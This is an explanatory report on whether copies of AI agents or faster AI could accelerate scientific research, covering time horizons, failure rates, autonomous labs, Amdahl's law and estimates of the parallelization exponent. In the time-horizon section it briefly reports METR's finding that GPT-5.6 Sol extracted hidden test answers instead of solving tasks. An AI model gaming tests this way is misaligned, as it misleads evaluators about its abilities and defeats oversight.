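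An agent's early choices also affect its final result. Cai and colleagues started eight runs of the same agent on the same task, and their best scores ranged from 68 to 100. The gaps remained even after much more computing. The researchers mapped the solutions by how similar their approaches were and found that each run mostly stayed in one region, which they call an "idea basin". An agent that settles on a poor approach in the first hour may spend the next fifty refining it. Having four fresh agents continue from the same files and keeping the best of them raised the average to 0.71.

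Errors can also lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, a task that needs no planning. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 steps. The researchers then changed the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made at step 100. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect. The agents in the 2026 experiments mostly reason this way, so this effect probably explains less of their decline than the first two causes do.

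### What a time horizon measures

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. News reports often describe an AI system as able to "work for 16 hours". That figure usually comes from the time horizon, so it refers to how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the agent runs.

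The hours in a time horizon therefore measure a task's difficulty. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes, or run for three days and fail. CORAL's agents used hundreds of millions of tokens after their last improvement, which would not have raised their time horizon.

The latest estimates are imprecise because the tests have too few tasks long enough to measure the best models. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only 5 of the 228 test tasks were that long (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) described cases in which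 the model extracted hidden test answers instead of solving the task. METR did not consider any of the figures for this model reliable.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of the new tasks required models to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent could usefully spend the same number of hours choosing a research question.

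### A constant chance of failure

If an agent can do a day's work, it might seem that it could simply do another day's work afterwards. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained why this may not follow. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that failing any of them ruins the whole, and that the chance of failing is the same for every minute of human working time. The success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. For an agent with a 50% time horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

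S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of getting one day's work right, a 25% chance of getting two days' work right, and about a 3% chance of getting a whole five-day week right. Under the formula, the horizon for an 80% chance of success is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the horizon for a 99% chance is about one seventieth as long.

The measured drop is somewhat steeper than this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord later changed his mind about the constant failure rate, after Gus Hamilton fitted a formula that allows the rate to change and found that it declined during a task for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord concluded that agents do better on very long tasks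 than his constant-rate formula predicts, and worse on short ones. Human success rates fell off even more slowly on long tasks.

This conclusion is now in doubt as well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that mixing easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to decline even when it is constant within each task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate barely falls, from 47% on 100-minute tasks to 44% on 200-minute tasks, because nearly all the successes at those lengths come from the easy tasks.

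Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, the difference comes from the tasks. He found no model for which the data clearly showed a declining failure rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the data suggested a failure rate that rises as the task goes on, though this depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the times humans took on the tasks.

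These models apply to tasks in which one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. In the optimisation tasks above, a bad attempt wastes only the money spent on it, because the harness keeps the best earlier solution. Frequent checks can make other kinds of research more like this. If somebody checks Monday's work and redoes it until it is right, the chance of finishing Tuesday's work goes back to 50%.

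### Laboratories that run through the night

Robots can run physical experiments around the clock, using expensive equipment that would otherwise sit idle on nights and weekends. In *A Mobile Robotic Chemist* (2020), Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a wheeled robot with an arm that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments, looking for mixtures that would help a catalyst produce hydrogen from water under light. A search algorithm used earlier results to choose each new batch, varying ten ingredients and conditions. The robot did 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, and found mixtures about six times as active as the ones it started with. Because the algorithm worked from a table of measurements, it had no long conversation history that needed clearing.

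The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, had the less clearly defined task of making solid materials that computer calculations had predicted but that, as far as its builders knew, nobody had made. Software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days of continuous operation.

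In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought that about two thirds were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the calculations had assumed, and that the automated analysis had mistaken these for the predicted materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots produced samples day and night, but if Leeman and colleagues are right, the extra hours yielded no new materials.

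Even a laboratory that never closes may spend much of its time waiting for reactions to finish. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this waiting in a system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a stream of liquid. Earlier systems set the conditions, waited up to an hour and took one measurement. The new one changes the conditions continuously and measures the stream about every half second, which gave at least ten times as much data in the same time.

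## Which research can be divided among copies, and which steps must wait?

Extra copies shorten only the part of a project that can be done in parallel, so they help more when that part is larger. In 2026 several groups ran hundreds or thousands of agents on work that divides easily, and their figures give some idea of how much time the extra agents saved.

### One agent per clinical trial

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents organised like a drug company. An agent called the Chief Scientific Officer takes a question from a human scientist, divides it among specialist agents and combines their answers. In the largest test, the researchers asked which properties of a drug's target (what the drug acts on in the body, usually a protein) are associated with success in clinical trials.

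The data covered 55,984 trials, whose results were scattered across registries, scientific papers, company announcements and regulators' documents. *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka*, a Polish news report from Spider's Web, describes how the system collected them. The system started 37,075 agents and gave each one a single trial. The agent looked first in the official registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. If the registry had no result, it searched for a published paper, and then other sources. It then determined whether the trial had met its goal, gathered the reported side effects and entered everything in a standard form.

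The agents finished in about 6 hours. The researchers calculated that a single agent would have needed about 1,839 hours, or more than 76 days. These figures give the speed-up and the length of an average job:

speed-up = 1,839 ÷ 6 ≈ 300

average job = 1,839 hours ÷ 37,075 ≈ 3 minutes

So 37,075 agents made the work only about 300 times faster. If all of them had started together, the task would have taken as long as the slowest job, which was probably well under six hours. Six hours is enough time for 120 average jobs in a row. Most likely, only about 300 agents were running at any moment, with a new one starting whenever another finished. Companies that sell access to models limit how many requests a customer can send at once, and so do many public databases. Failed attempts and a few very slow jobs could also have added time. The work would have finished just as soon with 300 copies that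 each handled about 120 trials in turn.

Once the agents had filled in the records, the system could look for patterns in them. Drugs that target genes active mainly in particular cell types were 40% more likely to advance from Phase I, the first small safety trials, to Phase II. They were also 48% more likely to reach the market and had 32% lower rates of adverse events. These are correlations in old data, and Stanford's project website, *The Virtual Biotech*, describes the system's results as hypotheses that need further testing.

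*Science* published the study in September 2026. According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, cataloguing and analysing the trials took less than a week, so the six hours of parallel reading may have been only part of the work. The Stanford researchers said human teams could have needed years.

### One agent per gene

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026) described a similar project with PerturbAI, a biotechnology company, and Scripps Research, a biomedical institute. The data came from a laboratory experiment that PerturbAI had already finished. Orelli's *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (2026) reported that the company had disrupted 1,947 disease-related genes in the brains of 74 mice and profiled more than 7.7 million cells.

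Nearly 2,000 agents went through these results in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). Each agent took one disrupted gene, studied how the cells had responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the reports into what they called a "reasoning atlas".

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes two of the leads. Disrupting DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare disease with Parkinson-like symptoms, increased the activity of genes that produce cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier findings that cells make more cholesterol when they have trouble transporting it. The other lead concerns Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to regulate cell growth. In certain neurons of the cerebellum, which helps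 coordinate movement, disrupting Tsc1 had different effects from disrupting Tsc2. Even here, the comparison that revealed this difference had to wait for the results for both genes.

The researchers also gave the whole task to a single agent and asked biologists to compare the reports without knowing which system had written them. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), gives the results for 20 pairs of reports. The biologists preferred the many agents' report in 75% of their judgments, preferred the single agent's in 16.7%, and called a tie in 8.3%. On the largest workload, the many agents cited more than 700 references and the single agent cited 11.

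This comparison doesn't separate the possible benefit of dividing the task from that of running many agents at the same time. Each of the many agents began with an empty session and one gene, while the single agent had to fit everything into one session. Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents do worse as their sessions grow. One agent that handled the genes in turn, with a fresh session for each, might therefore have produced equally good reports in at most 1,947 × 32 minutes, or about 43 days. If so, the reports were better because the task was divided, and running the agents at the same time only delivered them sooner.

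The researchers estimated that people would need several months to a year to do the same analysis. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* notes that no human team did the work for comparison, and that the experts' preferences do not measure how often the reports are right. The study is a preprint that other scientists have not yet formally reviewed, and its proposed explanations still need laboratory tests.

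### Amdahl's law

Reading trial records and interpreting gene data are each one stage of a longer project. Amdahl's law, the formula Sotala cited, gives how much faster the whole project becomes when one stage is sped up.

Suppose that one worker would need a total time of 1. A share p of the work can be divided among any number of workers, and the remaining share, 1 − p, cannot. With n workers, the divisible share takes p/n, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/n. The speed-up S is the old total divided by the new one:

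S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

As n grows, p/n approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). The table shows how soon this limit begins to matter.

| Divisible share of the work | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If 90% of a project can be divided among workers, the other 10% takes as long as before, so no number of workers can make the project more than ten times faster. Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves less than 1% of the original time.

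PerturbAI needed months to produce the data for the gene study. If the experiment took four months, analysis by people would take six, and testing the best lead takes another four, the whole project would take fourteen months. Cutting the analysis to 32 minutes would make that stage thousands of times faster, but the project would still take eight months, making it 1.75 times faster overall.

Amdahl's law overstates the speedup in one way, because it leaves out the time needed to divide the work and combine the results. It also assumes that the project stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected to this second assumption in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), because people with more processors usually take on larger problems. A laboratory with a thousand copies could keep its project at 100 days, spend 10 of them on serial work, and fit 90,000 days' worth of divisible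 work into the other 90. The Virtual Biotech used its agents in roughly this way, since few research groups would have paid people to read tens of thousands of trial records. Larger projects help when a question needs more data, but they don't speed up an answer that depends on a long chain of steps.

### A project of 100 days

Amdahl's law is about adding workers. Copies might also think faster than people, which would shorten some steps that can't be divided among them. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days: 30 days of experiments that must be done in sequence, 20 days of thinking that must also be done in sequence, and 50 days of work that can be divided. For simplicity, assume the divisible work is all thinking, reading and writing code, so a faster thinker would finish it sooner too.

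| Who does the project | Experiments in sequence | Thinking in sequence | Divisible work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 30 | 20 | 0.05 | 50.05 | 2.0 |
| One mind at ten times human speed | 30 | 2 | 5 | 37 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 copies at ten times human speed | 30 | 2 | 0.005 | 32.005 | 3.1 |

One mind working at ten times human speed would finish about 13 days sooner than a thousand copies working at human speed. It would take a hundred times as long to do the divisible work, but that adds only five days, and it would save 18 days on the thinking that must be done in sequence. Most of the thousand copies add almost nothing, since ten copies at human speed would finish in 55 days and the other 990 would save only about five more.

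With both advantages combined, the project takes 32 days, and experiments take up 30 of them. Even an unlimited number of infinitely fast minds would finish only 3.3 times as fast as the one researcher. The tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects in biology would require shortening this project's experiments from 30 days to about 8.

The proportions are invented, and real ones vary widely between fields. A mathematician may need no experiments, while a cancer drug trial is mostly waiting.

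### Where the waiting comes from

An earlier system from the same Stanford group shows that planning may account for little of the remaining wait. The Virtual Lab is a small team of agents that designed nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, to bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) reports that the agents needed one to two hours of discussion for the core planning and a few days for the whole design, compared with weeks or months for a person. The agents could not run laboratory tests, so they handed their 92 designs to people at Biohub, a research nonprofit. John Pak of Biohub said the agents did not really know what equipment his laboratory had, so its scientists had to work out which suggestions to pursue.

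Some of the delay in laboratory work comes from what scientists study. Many human cell lines divide about once a day. A biologist who has edited a single cell and needs a thousand descendants must wait for ten rounds of division, or about ten days. More flasks would let her grow other cells at the same time, but would not make these cells ready any sooner.

A medical trial that tests whether a treatment helps people survive for five years has to follow them for five years. Enrolling more patients can show a difference in early deaths sooner, but it cannot show what happens in the fifth year. The Virtual Biotech proposed a treatment for lung cancer, an antibody that would carry a toxic drug to cells with a protein called B7-H3. Spider's Web noted that the system did not make the drug or give it to anyone. To find out whether such a treatment works, researchers must make the molecule, test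 it in the laboratory and then run several phases of trials, each depending on the one before. Business Today reported that the Stanford team plans to start with laboratory tests of other targets the system identified.

AI research has slow experiments too. Training a language model takes a long series of updates to its weights, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. With more chips, a developer can use more data for each update. But McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that beyond a certain amount of data per update, adding more hardly reduces the number of updates needed. While one model trains, copies can prepare other experiments, but experiments that depend on the finished model have to wait.

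Ideas can also depend on earlier results, even when no single step is slow. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search through DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA back into DNA. According to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026), 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens. That is about 220,000 per agent, close to Epoch AI's figure for one day of human thinking. The agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems from these, and then narrowed the candidates to 20.

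While checking the DNA near one candidate, an agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats that looked like those in CRISPR. Human scientists then found in an experiment that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. Similar molecules guide CRISPR to the DNA it cuts, which raised the question of whether this system can do something comparable. Nobody knows yet. The 950 agents could divide the search because each enzyme was a separate job, but they could not have divided the later steps the same way, since nobody had a reason to look for the short RNAs until an agent noticed the repeats. Trammell includes this kind of dependence in his growth model.

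### Problems that resist parallel computing

Computer scientists have studied the same issue in calculations, which don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Some calculations that look serial can be divided. To add a million numbers, one processor needs 999,999 additions in a row. With 500,000 processors, a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

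Problems like this belong to a class called NC. A parallel computer can solve them in very few rounds, a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. The number of processors it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. Every problem in NC is also in P, the class of problems that a single processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

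The P-complete problems are the main candidates for problems that can't be solved quickly in parallel. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for everything in P, but decades of work have not produced one. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that working out the output of a circuit of simple logic gates from its inputs is P-complete. Each gate needs the outputs of earlier gates, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead when the circuit is thousands of gates deep.

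*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies this theory to machine learning. It proposes that some important problems, including certain physical simulations and long chains of mathematical reasoning, need many steps that depend on one another, so more parallel computation cannot replace a longer sequence of steps. If the hypothesis is right, a thousand copies each thinking for a minute could not in general do the work of one copy thinking for a thousand minutes.

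These results apply to precisely defined problems and their hardest cases. A scientist can often accept an approximate answer or find an easier question that serves the same purpose. Many processors may also still solve a P-complete problem many times faster than one could. The theory makes it likely that some serial work will remain however clever the researchers are, but it gives no estimate of how much of science is serial.

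### Two software projects

Porting a program means rewriting it, usually in another programming language, so that it does the same things as before. The July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, is an example of a large software job that suits many agents. The old code already shows what each part of the new program should do, so agents can translate many files at once without waiting for one another's decisions. They can also run the old and new versions side by side to find mistakes. Some work still has to come last, because the translated parts must run together.

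In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a project whose work was easy to divide at first but later could not be divided at all. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. At first, the compiler failed many of the tests in a large collection. All 16 agents were useful because each picked a different failing test and fixed the cause.

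Then the agents tried to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system, which is one enormous program. They all ran into the same bug, each fixed it, and they overwrote one another's changes, so the sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files that the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs in different files. This worked only because a correct compiler already existed, and a team building something for the first time has no finished version to fill in for the missing parts.

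### Can serial steps be made parallel?

People who expect large gains from copied researchers can reply that the serial share of a project isn't fixed. Carlini reduced it with a better method, and scientists have often done the same with better instruments. PerturbAI, for example, needed only 74 mice because it disrupted different genes in different cells of the same brain. Disrupting one gene per animal would have required at least 1,947 mice, probably studied in batches. A cancer trial may measure within weeks whether tumours shrink instead of waiting years to count deaths, although a drug that shrinks tumours does not always help patients live longer.

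Another possibility is to run the next experiments before the first result is known. Suppose that every experiment has three possible results and that each result calls for a different next experiment. A laboratory that wants to do five steps at once must run the first experiment, the three that might come second, the nine that might come third, and so on. With k possible results and d steps, the total is

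1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1) = (k^d − 1) / (k − 1)

With three possible results at each step, five steps would take 121 experiments instead of 5, and ten steps would take 29,524 instead of 10. Copies could plan that many experiments cheaply, but the laboratory would have to pay for the equipment and materials. The method also fails if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a cell line, or if the important result is one that nobody listed.

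Simulation and extra equipment are the most direct ways to reduce waiting, and the robotics project *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both. It had AI agents teach robots to do delicate tasks with their hands. The robots pushed a T-shaped block into position, inserted pins into small holes, plugged graphics cards into computer boards and cut cable ties with scissors. Each agent wrote or changed its robot's control program, ran it, studied the recordings and tried again.

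Before this could run without people, the agents had to build an automatic way to judge each attempt and return everything to its starting position. They built it once for each task, with human feedback, and every robot could then use it.

Xiao and colleagues compared three AI systems on the block-pushing task. In simulation, all three succeeded, two of them within about two hours, but on real robots two of the three failed. The researchers explained that friction, the block's movement and the robots' behaviour vary in ways that the simulation leaves out. A simulation can save a lot of waiting when it closely matches the world, but someone has to run real experiments to find out whether it does.

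More robots did shorten the real experiments. The researchers gave each robot its own agent and let the agents copy successful ideas from one another. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for block-pushing from about five hours to two, and the time for inserting pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many robots made the work roughly two and a half times faster. Amdahl's law would predict this speedup if a little under a third of the work could not be divided, in which case adding more robots could never make the work much more than three times faster. This estimate is rough because the agents were searching for a good method rather than dividing up a fixed list of jobs.

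Part of the loss came from the agents having to keep up with one another. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time summarising what the others had done, and each robot spent a smaller share of the time running experiments. The team's rate of token use rose roughly in line with its size up to four agents, then jumped at eight. The total tokens needed to learn the task grew much faster than the time fell.

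## How much faster does research go when the number of researchers doubles?

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, eight robots with eight agents learned their tasks about two and a half times as fast as one. Economists summarise results like this by assuming that the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. Here 8^λ = 2.5, so λ is about 0.44. Doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress if λ were 1 and add nothing if λ were 0. Writers on AI often call λ the parallelization exponent, and forecasts of what copies could do depend heavily on its value.

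### The idea production function

The exponent belongs to an equation that economists call the idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as how much an economy produces from given labour and machines, or how efficiently a program uses a computer. L is the research input, and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, the last term shrinks as technology advances, which represents ideas getting harder to find.

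Jones (1995) pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that research effort in industrialized economies had risen enormously while growth had not sped up. He proposed a modified model because this contradicted older ones, which set λ at 1 and β at 0, so that a country that doubled its researchers would grow twice as fast for good.

The usual reason for a λ below 1 is duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher independently picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover about 9.6 different ideas on average, a hundred will cover about 63, and a thousand will cover practically all 100. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas covered by 6.6, equivalent to a λ of 0.82, but the second multiplies it by only 1.6, equivalent to a λ of 0.20. So λ can differ between small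 and large groups, and Cunningham and colleagues do not assume it is constant. A manager could prevent the duplication by giving every researcher a different idea, as long as there were enough ideas for everyone.

Ideas getting harder to find is a separate problem from duplicated work. If half the researchers in a field took a year off, the others would duplicate less of one another's work, but the remaining ideas would be as hard to find as before.

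*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the main estimate of a 2017 working-paper version, progress per researcher fell by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, or 18-fold in total. Other estimates of the total fall ranged from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which companies' research was counted.

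Bloom and colleagues got these figures by assuming a λ of 1, which attributes all of the decline to ideas getting harder to find. With a λ of 0.4, 18 times as many researchers would do only about 3.2 times as much useful research. Ideas would then have become about 3.2 times harder to find, and duplication would account for the rest of the decline. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that a lower λ would shrink the trend, but it would not reverse it.

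### Fifty times as many minds, or minds fifty times as fast

At a λ of 0.4, 50 times as many researchers would speed up progress by

50^0.4 ≈ 4.8 times

Suppose the number of researchers stays the same, but they think and run their experiments 50 times as fast. They do 50 years' worth of research in one calendar year. No more people are working side by side than before, so there is no extra duplication, and each discovery is available before the next project starts. Progress is 50 times faster at first, and slows only as ideas get harder to find. A laboratory would need about 17,700 times as many researchers, at the same λ, to match that initial speed.

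This advantage depends on the experiments also getting faster. In the 100-day project from the previous section, a mind that thinks 50 times as fast would finish only 3.2 times as fast if the experiments still took 30 days.

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of skilled workers. That spending also pays for instruments and materials, so doubling research effort by their measure means doubling both the researchers and their equipment. Doubling the number of AI copies without adding chips for experiments would probably achieve less than doubling both.

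### Estimates of the exponent

Erdil and colleagues got their most precise estimate from Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured its progress by how much less computing it needed to play at a given strength, and compared this with the number of tests its developers ran each day. The best fit was a λ of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. This is close to the value in the example above, but the input was tests of new versions of the program, so it is evidence about running more experiments and only indirectly about hiring or copying researchers. Developers may also have run more tests when the program seemed easy to improve, which would distort the estimate.

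For the whole United States economy between 1948 and 2014, the best fit for λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Within one standard error of that value, the speed-up from a 50-fold increase in researchers would range from 7 times to about 4,500 times. The estimate was not statistically different from zero at the usual significance level.

Sixty-seven years of data tell so little about λ because researchers and productivity both rose fairly steadily. When both grow at constant rates, the formula requires

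λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

Average growth rates give the ratio of λ to β, but neither value separately. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so λ/β is about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits these averages, and so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.5. But if the number of researchers suddenly increased 50-fold, progress would become 50 times faster with the first pair and 4.8 times faster with the second. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research input and productivity, so they had the equivalent of about three independent years of data for separating λ from β.

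They also looked at four areas of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), solving logic problems, and linear programming (a method of optimisation). They had only one measured rate of progress for each area, so they relied heavily on their starting assumptions. The central estimates of λ ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1, but every 90% interval ran from below 0.4 to above 5.

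*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a further problem with estimates for AI research. Laboratories added researchers and computing power over the same years, so the estimates may attribute to research effort some of the progress that came from having more chips, and therefore overstate the returns to research.

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates from many studies. Erdil and colleagues summarise the result as fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. However, Bloom and colleagues saw no consensus on the value of λ and noted that one economist had considered values above 1, because researchers can also help one another.

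Forecasters therefore have to choose a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues had also tried as a check on their results. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a default of 0.4 for software research, but another calculation in its documentation uses 0.14. The table shows how much the estimated speedup depends on this value.

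| λ | Where it comes from | Speed-up from twice as many researchers | Speed-up from 50 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main assumption of Bloom and colleagues | 2.0 | 50 |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 1.7 | 19 |
| 0.4 | Default in *GATE*, close to the chess estimate | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.14 | Another calculation in *GATE* | 1.1 | 1.7 |

### When many scientists arrived at once

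A better test of λ would be a sudden change in the number of researchers that was unrelated to how promising their field was. Political upheavals have occasionally caused such changes.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, several hundred of its mathematicians moved to the United States. Many worked in areas where Soviet mathematics was strong and had developed in partial isolation from the West. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared American mathematicians who worked in those areas with those who did not. The Americans facing Soviet competitors published less, wrote fewer outstanding papers and more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased total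 output.

Taken at face value, this points to a very low λ in a subject that needs almost no equipment. But universities had a limited number of posts and journals had a limited number of pages, which could have held down the number of papers even if the newcomers brought many good ideas. AI copies don't need posts, and a laboratory can use their results without publishing them. The study is better evidence about competition among scientists than about how fast a field runs out of useful work.

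Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found a very different effect in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014). They compared patenting in the fields of chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from new people entering those fields, since the inventors already there did not become more productive.

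The émigré chemists brought knowledge that few Americans had, and industry could employ people who wanted to use it. Another copy of a model that a laboratory already runs has only the same knowledge as the other copies. A new model with skills that existing ones lack would be a closer parallel to the émigrés. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because companies patent trivial inventions and leave some important discoveries unpatented.

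### Large teams and late projects

How researchers divide into teams also matters. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They counted a work as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing the earlier research it built on, because the work then seems to have replaced that research. If later papers cited both, the work seems to have developed existing ideas. Small teams produced more disruptive work, and large teams did more to develop what was already known. The pattern also appeared when the same person moved between small and large teams.

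Teams are not assigned at random, and a group may grow because its project is already well defined. Even if team size does cause the difference, the finding is more relevant to how to organise copies than to how many are worth running, since a laboratory with 3,000 copies could split them into a thousand teams of three.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, and somebody has to divide the tasks again. Communication also grows faster than the team. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

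Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. It describes a project that is already late, and he based it on experience, without a controlled comparison. In the formula, λ would be below zero at first, and the newcomers would bring some benefit once they had learned the work. Copies would avoid most of the training but would still have to divide tasks and coordinate. Carlini's sixteen agents had trouble with this when they all fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's changes.

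### What AI researchers expected

None of this human evidence includes minds that think faster. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The company would have enough extra chips to run them, while its computing power for training and experiments kept growing at the usual rate.

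The interviews took place in March 2024, well before the AI agents of 2026 existed. Each researcher estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how long several years of ordinary AI progress would take.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2, 10 years' in 4–5, 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 1.5 |
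| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in 0.3, 10 years' in 3–4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1, 10 years' in 1–2 |

Forethought summarised the range as 2 to 20 times. The researchers disagreed on whether the advantage would last. Researcher 4 expected it to shrink from tenfold over the first three years of progress to about threefold over ten years, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

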